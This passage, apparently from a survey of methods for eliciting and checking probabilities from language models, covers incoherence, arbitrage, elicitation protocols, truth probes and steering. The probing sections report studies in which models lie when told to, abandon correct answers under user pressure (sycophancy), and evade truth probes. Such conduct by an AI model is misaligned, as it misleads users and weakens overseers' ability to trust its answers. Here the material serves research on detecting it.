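The arbitrage profit also depends on which questions we ask. Adding a question can raise the profit but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new ticket. The first three answers about the product launches have a profit of 0, and the fourth raises it to 0.025. A profit of 0 therefore shows only that the answers so far are coherent, and two models can be compared fairly only on the same questions. Asking about everything is infeasible because each logically unrelated event doubles the number of atoms, and with it the number of inequalities in the program.

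### An early explanation from psychology

Psychologists had tested people with the same identities for years before Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics, and combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero. Two examples are

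Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B),

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

Z₁ has as many plus signs as minus signs, while Z₃ has one more plus than minus. People's answers average close to zero on balanced expressions like Z₁, are too high on expressions with one extra plus, and are about twice as far off on expressions with two. All four models showed the same pattern. The larger models deviated less, but none was coherent.

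Zhu and Griffiths suggested an explanation called the Bayesian Sampler, which Zhu and two other colleagues had proposed in 2020 for people's judgments. It assumes that a coherent probability θ lies behind each answer, but that the forecaster has no direct access to it. The forecaster imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens, and combines the count with a prior expectation centered on one half. If β is the strength of that prior, the average answer is

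(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, a true θ of 0.60 becomes 0.58 and a θ of 0.10 becomes 0.18. Every answer moves towards 0.5. The extra β / (N + 2β) terms cancel in an expression with equal numbers of plus and minus signs, but each additional plus sign leaves one term uncancelled. Z₃ has one additional plus sign, so it equals 0.1 on average here.

Anyone who knew N and β could invert the formula to recover θ, and with it a coherent distribution, if the formula fully explained the answers, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. Zhu and Griffiths concede that a forecaster who always answers 0.5 would show a similar pattern in the identities, and that a rival theory, in which noise corrupts the samples, also fits their results. They rely on other evidence, such as repeated answers varying most near 0.5, and on a theoretical analogy between predicting text and Bayesian inference.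 The pull towards 0.5 also doesn't explain the answers about L and C, which break the balanced identity Z₁ by 0.10.

Newer models make different mistakes. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 a task about US election results that people had done earlier. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 1. It still sometimes rated "A and B" as more probable than one of the two events but, unlike people, never as more probable than both.

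### Testing total probability when something is hidden

The rule of total probability allows a harder test, because a model can follow it only by reasoning about something it hasn't been told. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models short sets of records and asked about an event X that depended on a latent variable Z, a quantity that the model had to infer. The rule is

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X given z), summed over the possible values z.

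In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the records list how often some of the sources were right before. The hidden quantity is whether one source, a gazette, is careful, and the correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

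Potash asked for each of these five numbers in a separate call, so that no answer could influence another. Call the direct answer P̂(X), and let D be the figure that comes from putting the model's other answers into the rule. The residual is

r = log-odds of P̂(X) − log-odds of D,

with all probabilities cut off at 0.01 and 0.99. If a model put the chance of closure at 0.35 while its other answers gave 0.307, the residual would be −0.619 − (−0.814) = 0.195.

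Other items asked about machine faults or about claims with several linked parts, which used invented names so that the models could not answer from memory. Some items stated every probability, and others used only words such as "usually". Every model answered the same 1,590 prompts, which covered 95 items. Of these, 90 tested total probability with a hidden variable and 5 tested a related rule about cause and effect.

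A residual can have two causes. The model's judgments may be inconsistent, or its answers may simply move around when the wording changes. To separate the two, Potash asked some questions in three wordings: "What is the probability that …", "How likely is it that …" and "Estimate the probability that …". The residual for test i in wording k is then

rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ,

where μᵢ is the part that persists and eᵢₖ is noise from the wording. The variance of the three residuals within each test, averaged over all n tests, gives an estimate σ² of the noise variance. Averaging three wordings leaves a third of that variance, so Potash subtracts it:

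persistent incoherence² = (1/n) Σᵢ r̄ᵢ² − σ²/3,

where r̄ᵢ is the average of the three residuals. If the result is negative, Potash counts it as zero.

Suppose one model's residuals in the three wordings are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on every test, and another's are −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The residuals' average sizes are similar, 0.30 for the first model and 0.27 for the second. But the first model has a noise variance of 0.01 and a persistent incoherence of √(0.09 − 0.0033) = 0.29. The second has a noise variance of 0.13 and a persistent incoherence of 0, because its residuals average to zero.

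The results, all in log-odds, were:

| Model | Mean size of residual | Persistent incoherence | Noise from wording | Mean error of direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
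| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The two best models differed from their own implied answers by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual for different reasons. GLM's answers varied mostly with the wording, so averaging several of them should help, but much of Gemini's inconsistency would remain however many answers were averaged. The estimates of persistent incoherence are rough because they are based on 83 tests. Only the estimates for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku were clearly above zero, and the true figure for Opus could be as high as 0.14.

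A constant correction wouldn't remove the persistent part, because most of the inconsistency in both Haiku and Gemini varied from item to item. On average, Haiku's direct answers were too high compared with its other answers, and Gemini's were too low. These opposite directions count against one bias common to all models, but they don't rule out something like the Bayesian Sampler within a single model, because a pull towards 0.5 would also affect some items more than others.

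Vague wording and lack of effort don't explain the failures well. Haiku's mean residual was 0.11 when the fault-diagnosis items gave only verbal descriptions, but 0.80 on the linked claims, which were also described verbally. Gemini's residuals were 0.08 and 0.64. GPT and Opus used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Gemini, GLM, Grok and DeepSeek used 4,400 to 16,900. Within each model, wordings that led to longer reasoning did not make the answers more or less coherent.

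### Why incoherent answers tend to be wrong

Answers with larger residuals were further from the truth. The rank correlation between residual and error ranged from 0.40 to 0.62 across the models. Gemini's direct answers had a mean error of 0.41 log-odds when the residual was at most 0.1, and 1.68 when it was above 0.5.

Potash notes that part of this is arithmetic. Let e and d be the errors, in log-odds, of the direct answer and the figure D. Both errors are measured from the same true value, which cancels when we subtract, so the residual r equals e − d. Therefore |r| can't exceed |e| + |d|. If the residual is 1, at least one of the two figures must be off by 0.5 or more.

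If e and d were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, this effect alone would give the sizes of r and e a correlation of about 0.46. Potash's statistic is slightly different, but close enough that the reported correlations don't show any deeper connection between incoherence and error. A large residual is still a useful warning, because a user can compute it without knowing the truth.

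A small residual is only weak evidence that the answers are accurate. If a model misreads the records in the same way for every question, e and d are equal and the residual is zero. Even where residuals were at most 0.1, the models' direct answers had mean errors of 0.21 to 0.41.

Paleka and colleagues found a similar link when comparing whole forecasters. For some checks, such as the one on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was above 0.9, while other checks were hardly informative. This may partly be because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

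A user can't tell from the residual which of two conflicting figures to believe. Among Gemini's most incoherent answers, the figure from the rule was closer to the truth in 64% of cases, but for Haiku it was closer in only 28%. In one cause-and-effect item, DeepSeek gave 0.6735 as the chance that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. That is the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, most of which came from the older production line. DeepSeek's other answers were all correct and implied the right figure, 0.605.

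## Choosing the questions and how to ask them

An incoherence score depends on both the model and how it is questioned. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiments on stock returns, GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it got all the questions at once. When it got them separately, an irrelevant remark could make its answers about ten times as incoherent. Anyone who collects probabilities therefore has to decide which events to ask about, whether to ask about them together, what to count as the model's probability, how many wordings to use, and whether to let the model reason first.

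### Which events to include

Andrews and Sarkar picked 50 trading days from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. They gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, in standard deviations, but not its name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with edges at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges are the atoms, and every event is a set of atoms, so there are 2⁴ − 2 = 14 events apart from the impossible one and the certain one. They asked each question in a fresh session, as if different users were asking. Across 15 models and all variants of the experiment, they collected 365,100 answers.

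In one of the worse cases, the stated probability was 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability stated for the whole range. A bettor who stakes a third on each event is guaranteed a third of that difference, or 0.011.

The average arbitrage profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, 1 or 0) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. This is probably because next-day returns are mostly luck, so even an excellent forecaster can't score much better than a mediocre one. The two rankings still largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.91.

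Questions that linked two stocks raised incoherence. Some rise is unsurprising, since extra questions can never lower the profit, so the researchers also compared question sets of equal size. Each set had four questions about stock A alone and four about A and B together. In the "linked" sets, the four joint questions split one of A's ranges completely:

P(A in range 1) = P(A in 1, B in 1) + P(A in 1, B in 2) + P(A in 1, B in 3) + P(A in 1, B in 4).

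In the "dispersed" sets, each joint question was about a different range of A, so the answers only had to satisfy inequalities such as P(A in 1, B in 2) ≤ P(A in 1). The profit was on average 0.001 higher for the linked sets than for the dispersed sets. In a similar test with one stock on two days, the difference was 0.002, as large as GPT-OSS-120B's entire profit in the basic experiment.

A tester should ask about the events that matter and enough others to link their probabilities by equations. For the two product launches, the tester would ask about L, C, "L and C", and "L or C". Each added event requires another question, and an event logically unrelated to the rest also increases the number of atoms.

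The check also fails if the events aren't related in the way the tester thinks. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked whether Nvidia's share price would close below $100 on any day in 2026 and whether it would "dip under the $100 mark" at least once that year, and treated the two as the same event. A share can dip below $100 at noon and close above it, so a coherent forecaster could give the second question a higher probability. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by defining all three labels in every question and stating that exactly one applied.

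### Separate questions or one joint query

Andrews and Sarkar tried three ways of grouping the 14 questions for GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about an event and its complement in the same query lowered incoherence. Pairing less closely related events raised it. Putting all 14 questions in one query lowered it to roughly what rounding alone would cause. The gain must come from having related questions in the same prompt, since merely having more questions there didn't help.

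A model may give more coherent answers to questions asked together because one distribution lies behind all of them. Separate questions might obscure that distribution, perhaps because the model handles each wording a little differently. Joint questioning would then be the best way to recover a belief state. Alternatively, the model may have no such distribution and simply make its answers agree when they appear in the same context. In that case, the coherence would come from asking the questions together, not from an existing belief state.

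Filbry and colleagues compared asking models related questions in separate chats with asking them in a single chat. They drew the questions from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions about real events, and wrote ten scenarios for each of three rules: an event and its negation must add up to 1, a stricter threshold can't be more probable than a looser one, and two wordings of the same event must get the same probability. In separate chats, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. In a single chat, Gemini broke the rules in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. The researchers counted any deviation, however small, so these figures measure how often the answers conflicted but not by how much.

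They conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a persistent common representation across chats. Their single-chat method supports a more specific conclusion, because they asked the questions one after another and left the earlier answers in view. For the first question, the model received exactly the same text as in a separate chat, so we learn nothing new about that event from the single chat. All of the improvement must come from later answers fitting in with earlier ones. This favors the second explanation, at least for questions asked in sequence, but doesn't prove it, because the first answer might be sound and the model might misjudge the later question only when it is asked alone.

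Changing the order of the questions would be a better test, because the order would make no difference if one distribution lay behind the answers. Suppose a model answers the questions about the product launches as it did separately, but adjusts its last answer to fit the others. If someone asks about L, C and "L and C" first, it answers 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20, and must then give 0.90 for "L or C". If someone starts with "L or C", followed by L and then C, it answers 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, and must then give 0.30 for "L and C". Both sets are coherent, but they disagree about the chance that both firms launch.

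A query that lists all the questions at once is harder to interpret. The model sees every question before it answers any, so it could assign probabilities to the four ranges and add them up. Its answers would then be coherent in any order, but it might have made up the distribution just for that query. A tester can check this by comparing the joint answers with the separate ones. GPT-OSS-120B's separate answers were, on average, within about 0.2 percentage points of some coherent distribution, so it makes sense to check whether the joint query produces the same distribution.

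Some evidence suggests that answers given together depend more on each other and less on the facts. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other positions, either one per query or all in one list. The lists were more internally consistent but less faithful to the given points, and warning the models that the data left the curve undetermined affected the lists less. Heights given in separate queries still formed coherent curves, so separate questions can also reveal a common structure. The study did not test forecasts, and the models answered without reasoning. Similarly, *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) attributes models' apparent skill at producing batches of random numbers to each number being conditioned on the ones before it.

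Newer models still behave differently in the two formats. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked about A, B, "B and A" and "B or A" in four separate calls or in one. With GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, asking separately raised the probability of "B and A" relative to B by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points. But asking jointly doesn't always help. When Li and colleagues sent all ten of their questions in one request to Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities directly, its answers were just as incoherent and changed no more than when a request was repeated.

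Asking for each probability separately gives better evidence of whether the answers reflect anything stable, although it takes one call per question. A joint query produces a nearly coherent set in a single call, but that coherence alone is little evidence of what the model would answer in other queries.

### A written number, a token probability or a count

Li and colleagues compared two ways of getting a probability from Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning switched off. One was the probability of "yes" as the first token of the answer, rescaled so that "yes" and "no" add up to 1. The other was a number the model wrote. They used 480 pairs of questions. In each pair, one question asked whether a label was X and the other asked whether it was not X.

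| | First-token probability | Written number |
|---|---|---|
| Average total for the two questions (should be 1) | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs where both answers favor "no" | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs where both answers favor "yes" | 4 | 47 |

The written numbers were much more coherent, but rounding may explain part of this. The model used only eight different values in 960 answers, and 70% of its answers were 0.05 or 0.95, which happen to add up to 1. The two methods also err in opposite directions, so mixing them across questions would add contradictions.

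Token probabilities can make the numbers a model writes less coarse. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging over the digits the model could have written. Suppose a model writes "95", but its first digit had probability 0.7 of being 9 and 0.3 of being 8, and the second digit was certain to be 5 in either case. The average is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 85 = 92. This requires access to the token probabilities, and the probability of the second digit should be conditional on the first.

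It's less clear which method is more accurate. In Kim and Kang's experiment, a right answer had a higher written confidence than a wrong one with probability 0.702. For token probabilities, the same measure was 0.568 with one text before the answer and 0.757 with another, so either method can look better. The two methods also seem to measure largely different things. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of an answer explained only about 5% of the variation in written confidence. Noise in the written confidence can't fully account for this, because one rating explained about 40% of the variation in a repeat rating.

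For forecasts, the written number is the better default, for the reason Wagner and Abend gave and because it works with any model. Smolin and Wilder also found, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), that a single written probability from the best models had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

Another option is to ask "Will it rain tomorrow?" many times and use the share of yes answers as the probability. With n independent answers, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), so it takes 100 calls to bring it down to 0.05 when p is one half. The larger problem is that models tend to give the more likely answer every time, as Foster found with letters. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports the same pattern for every model tested. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models described the required distribution correctly in their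 reasoning and still failed to sample from it. The models in these experiments were told which probabilities to use. If a model can't answer yes 30% of the time when told to, it is unlikely to do so just because it puts the chance of rain at 30%. The share of yes answers therefore mostly measures how consistently the model gives its best guess.

### How many wordings, and what to leave out

Andrews and Sarkar added seven notes to their stock questions, including the remark about morning coffee. Most of the notes raised GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence significantly. The largest increases came from "my gut says the probability is around 70%" and "I'm feeling really optimistic about this", but a note that the person's phone battery was at 70% also raised it. A gut feeling might count as weak evidence about the stock, but the updated answers should still be coherent with each other.

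Relevant information could also make the model's answers less coherent. Incoherence rose when the prompt named the company and rose much more when it also included a news headline. Telling the model to count how many past returns fell in each range made its answers less coherent, but giving it the counts made them more coherent. At least for this model, it is better to do the arithmetic beforehand and put the result in the prompt.

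Rewording a question can change the answer more than repeating it does. Li and colleagues found that Jev's answers to identical questions differed by 0.012 on average, but its answers to "the label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z", which describe the same event, differed by 0.060. For GPT-OSS-120B, averaging five repeats helped only slightly, because its repeated answers were nearly always identical.

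Averaging over different wordings is more promising. The arbitrage profit of averaged answers is never higher than the average of the separate profits, and it can be much lower. If one wording gives an event and its opposite 0.50 and 0.60, and another gives them 0.50 and 0.40, each pair allows a profit of 0.05. The averages are both 0.50, which allows no profit. Averaging three wordings removes two thirds of the variance from independent noise, and adding three more would remove only another sixth.

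Asking for several estimates in one reply is not a substitute. Jhang asked models for five estimates with weights and averaged them. Only one effect was clearly larger than a threshold set in advance, and it made the answers worse. After being told that something had happened, GPT-OSS-120B gave it a probability about 10 percentage points lower than when asked for a single number. In a later experiment, asking for weights changed the estimates themselves and raised the average error on problems with a known answer by 2.75 points. Using those weights in the average changed the error by only 0.05 points.

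How a question is asked may not matter much for a single forecast, but it matters more to someone who has to combine several answers. *OpenEstimate* (2025) varied the system prompt, the way of asking, and the temperature or reasoning effort for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, and found no consequential effect on accuracy or calibration. This is consistent with the stock experiment, where coherence varied far more than accuracy.

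### Whether to let the model reason

Reasoning helps when there is something to calculate. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B the result of a test on an invented protein, along with the distributions needed to work out which protein it was. Without reasoning, the model gave the two remaining candidates probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357. With reasoning it gave 0.967 and 0.033, which is correct.

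The benefit of reasoning is doubtful for forecasts. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that stated confidence was about the same with and without reasoning. On 67% of questions, the answer the model gave when made to reply immediately matched its most common answer after reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) likewise found no consistent improvement from more reasoning effort. In that study, ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so at most 44% of the time for any combination of model and effort.

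Reasoning also adds randomness. Smolin and Wilder had two models, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and DeepSeek V3.2, write several pieces of reasoning about the same case and then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variance in the answers came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. If V is the variance of a single answer, the average of k answers after each of m pieces of reasoning has variance

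V/(2m) + V/(2mk).

If half of the variance V of a single answer comes from the reasoning that precedes it, averaging five answers given after the same reasoning reduces the variance only to 0.6V. Generating new reasoning for each answer reduces it to 0.2V, so it is better to do this when averaging.

Reasoning also makes token probabilities harder to use. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, reasoning concentrated the probability on the leading answer for two thirds of the questions, so a high token probability after reasoning may only mean that the model has chosen an answer.

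### A protocol

1. List the events that matter and add the complements, "and" events and "or" events that connect them by equations. Write out the atoms, and check that every supposed paraphrase really describes the same event.
2. Fix the model version, system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting, and save the full text of every prompt. Include the same relevant facts in every question and leave out personal remarks.
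3. Ask each question in a new conversation, in at least three wordings, and request a written probability with several decimal places. Allow reasoning if the question involves a calculation, and use the same setting for all questions.
4. Repeat one wording exactly, to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.
5. Compute the arbitrage profit for each wording, and then for the averages over wordings. If averaging removes most of it, the wording was the main problem.
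6. Ask all the questions in one query, and then again in a different order. Compare both sets of answers with the separate averages, using the spread between wordings as a guide to what counts as a real difference.
7. If the joint answers are the same in both orders and close to the separate averages, use them. Otherwise keep the separate averages and correct them by an explicit method, so that anyone can see how much each answer had to change.

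For the two product launches, this takes twelve separate questions, four repeats and two joint queries, or 18 calls in all.

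## Reading probabilities from activations with labelled examples

A language model's written answers depend on how someone asks, so some researchers try to read probabilities from the network itself. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small function that turns these numbers into a probability, in this case that a statement is true. The probes in this section learn from statements that people have labelled true or false.

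### Building a probe

1. **Collect statements.** Their truth should be settled, and the model should be in a position to know it. Examples are "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false).
2. **Record activations.** Run each statement through the model and save the activations at one layer, usually for a token at the end. Information only flows forward through the text, so earlier tokens carry no trace of the later words.
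3. **Fit a classifier.** A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score s, and returns 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts the weights until true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones get probabilities near 0.
4. **Calibrate it on statements held back from training.** If only 60% of the statements that get about 0.73 are true, calibration changes 0.73 to 0.60.
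5. **Test it on new subjects.** A probe trained on cities and companies should also work on animals.

Suppose there are two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.2 and −0.4, and a constant of −1. The score is then 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. Real models have thousands of activations per token at each layer.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used Azaria and Mitchell's method, with small neural networks as probes, on LLaMA 30B, which has 33 billion parameters. They had seven sets of statements, and each time trained the probes on six and tested them on the seventh. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the subject of the statements and the layer probed.

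### What the probability refers to

A calibrated probe estimates the probability that a statement with given activations is labelled "true". This estimate depends on the training set as well as the model. Suppose a pattern of activations is equally common among true and false statements. A probe trained on equal numbers of each gives it a probability of 0.50, but a probe trained on nine true statements for every false one gives it 0.90. The model is the same in both cases, so at most one of these numbers can be the model's own probability.

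Levinstein and Herrmann give a related analogy in which someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. Similarly, training rewards a probe for accuracy regardless of what the model does with the information.

Three claims are easy to run together here:

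- The activations contain information about whether a statement is true.
- The model uses that information to produce its output.
- The probabilities for different statements fit one joint distribution.

High accuracy on new subjects is evidence for the claim about information. It leaves the claims about use and coherence open.

### When probes fail on new statements

Even an accurate probe may be detecting something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of their test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On scientific facts, accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "doesn't" would have got about 18% right, because it would be wrong about every negation whose original it got right. So the negation affected the probes, but far too little. After the original facts and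 550 negated statements about companies were added to the training set, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

They concluded that the probes had probably learned some other property that coincides with truth in the training set, such as "true and contains no negation" or "commonly believed". More varied statements would rule out some of these properties. But people can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and such statements tend to be commonly believed and easy to check. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as agreement with the majority of examples in the training data. A probe that detects this agreement would fail where most texts are wrong. The problem is worse for forecasts, since nobody can label them until the events are over.

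Later work has answered part of the criticism. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) credit Bürger and colleagues with explaining that the failures on negation occur because information about truth occupies two dimensions of the activations, not one. They also found that, in Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four.

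The same probes failed on two kinds of lying. They ranked an honest answer above a dishonest one with a probability of about 0.55, where guessing gives 0.50. In one test, the researchers asked a science question, then asked it again with a note that the user was an expert and favored a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, though some switches may have been honest, because an expert's opinion is evidence. In the other test, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and counted a true statement as the lie because it went against the instruction. On this test, a probe that detected only literal truth would score near 0 and one that detected only obedience would score near 1, so a score of 0.55 matches neither.

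When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on everything, including both kinds of lying, it did about as well on each as the best specialized probe. This corrects the earlier argument, because it shows that a probe's failure on new material doesn't prove the model lacks a general signal for truth. A narrow training set may not reveal that signal. But broader training only helps with material that someone thought to include, and the researchers warn that new kinds of deception may still go undetected.

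Surrounding text is another difficulty. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) was among the first papers to examine it, and reported that the direction a probe reads depends on context. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measured the gap between the activations of true and false statements, and found that adding context to only one of the two groups widened the gap by 27% to 89% in a LLaMA model. If a probe's score grew by half as a result, a probability of 0.73 would become 0.82 without any change in the statement. A probe calibrated on statements without context may therefore need recalibrating before anyone uses it in a conversation.

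### Steering as a test of use

Researchers test whether a model uses a signal by changing the signal and checking whether the model's output changes. In steering, they do this by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model is running.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested linear probes against four proposed criteria for belief, one of which is that the model uses what the probe reads. They found that steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what models did. Some probes read the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, and others read single attention heads, which move information between tokens. The results were most encouraging for the attention heads.

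Yang (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found that models retract a wrong answer only when a belief signal in their activations marks it as wrong, and that steering this signal changes whether they retract. The signal often disagreed with the same model's answers to direct factual questions. So a model can use a signal that conflicts with its other answers, which counts against treating the signal as the model's one belief about the matter.

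A signal can be readable in parts of a network where changing it has little effect. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when a model was about to abandon a correct answer under pressure from the user. The probes worked in several parts of the network, but steering worked best in a small number of attention heads in the middle layers.

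Ying and colleagues found a similar gap between reading and steering. They steered Llama-8B along different truth directions and measured the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities for a correct and an incorrect answer. Directions specific to one subject raised this logarithm by 0.05 on average, which makes the ratio about 5% larger. The direction that worked for every subject lowered it by 0.07. They suggest one possible explanation, that the general direction is a mixture of specific ones and only the specific ones affect the output. The test may also have put the general direction at a disadvantage, since it used only factual questions and that direction also reflected sycophancy. The effects were small and rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

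*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires that a representation not only affect the model's output but also be used as a belief would be, so replacing false beliefs with true ones should generally improve the model's performance. A stricter test for probabilities would check whether related probabilities change to match, because steering that changes only the answer to the original question hasn't changed a belief. If steering raises the stated probability that the first firm launches its product from 0.60 to 0.70, the probability that it doesn't should fall to 0.30, and the probability that at least one firm launches should be no lower than 0.70.

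### Conditional statements and graded stability

Samantha Dies, Branden Fitelson and Tina Eliassi-Rad went beyond single statements in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They probed 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about city locations, uses of medicines and word definitions. About half the statements were negated.

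Their probes classify statements as true, false or neither. For "neither", they used statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", on which a model should suspend judgment. They trained on about 55% of the statements, calibrated on 20% and tested on the rest, keeping each city, medicine or word in only one part. For each model and subject, they used the layer where the calibrated probe predicted the labels best.

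A statement counts as a belief if "true" is the most probable of its three labels. Each model's threshold, t, is the lowest probability of "true" among its beliefs, and ranged from 0.36 to 0.56. Another probe, trained on sentences of the form "Given x, P", gives a probability of "true" for every belief P paired with every other statement x that the model did not disbelieve. The graded stability of P is the share of these statements x for which that probability stays above t.

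Suppose a model believes that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, each with probability 0.90, and t is 0.50. The table gives invented probabilities for each belief given another statement.

| Given that … | Paris is in France | Oslo is in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | – | 0.88 |
| Oslo is in Norway | 0.91 | – |
| Surat is in India | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.78 | 0.72 |
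| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.84 | 0.35 |

The probability of the belief about Paris stays above 0.50 in all four cases, so its stability is 1. The probability of the belief about Oslo stays above 0.50 in three of the four, so its stability is 0.75, although the model is equally confident of both. In the real data, probability alone accounted for 39% to 47% of the variation in stability in a typical model.

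The probability for "Given x, P" differs from an ordinary conditional probability because the training labels mark the sentence as "neither" when x is false. When x is true or neither, the sentence has the same label as P. In the rain table, where every event is either true or false, "Given that it rains, the train is late" is true with probability 0.20, false with probability 0.10, and neither with probability 0.70, which is the probability that it stays dry. The ordinary conditional probability is 0.67. Dies and colleagues use the figure that corresponds to 0.20 so that a shift towards "neither" counts against a belief. When they used the one that corresponds to 0.67 instead, nearly every belief had a stability close to 1, but the order of the beliefs was similar, with typical rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.81.

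### Whether less stable beliefs give way

To see whether stability predicts behavior, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had almost the same probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged the answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced." After each challenge they measured the probability of the original answer. If it starts at 0.95 and moves to 0.85, then 0.90, then 0.75, the average movement is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.10.

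| | City locations | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical stability | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Models whose less stable beliefs moved more | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Median extra movement per challenge | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Median distance from coherence | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.062 |

The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the extra movement was only 1 to 3 percentage points, and in 24 combinations the 95% interval included zero. The combinations also share statements and model families, so they are not independent evidence. The overall direction is fairly convincing, but the measure would be a weak guide to how much a particular belief will move.

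Changes in a model's beliefs are not always bad, since a model that never gives up a false belief is also very stable. The challenges contained no evidence that should have changed the model's beliefs.

A similar pattern appears in written answers. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu and colleagues scored how well a model's answer to a question fits its answers to related questions, and found that high-scoring answers held up better when the surrounding text interfered. Someone who only wants to identify fragile answers may not need access to activations.

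### How close the readings are to coherent

For each pair of statements, Dies and colleagues had nine probabilities: three each for P, for x and for "Given x, P". At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent for any model and subject. To measure how far off the others were, the researchers found the nearest coherent set and computed

distance = √( sum of the nine squared changes / 9 ).

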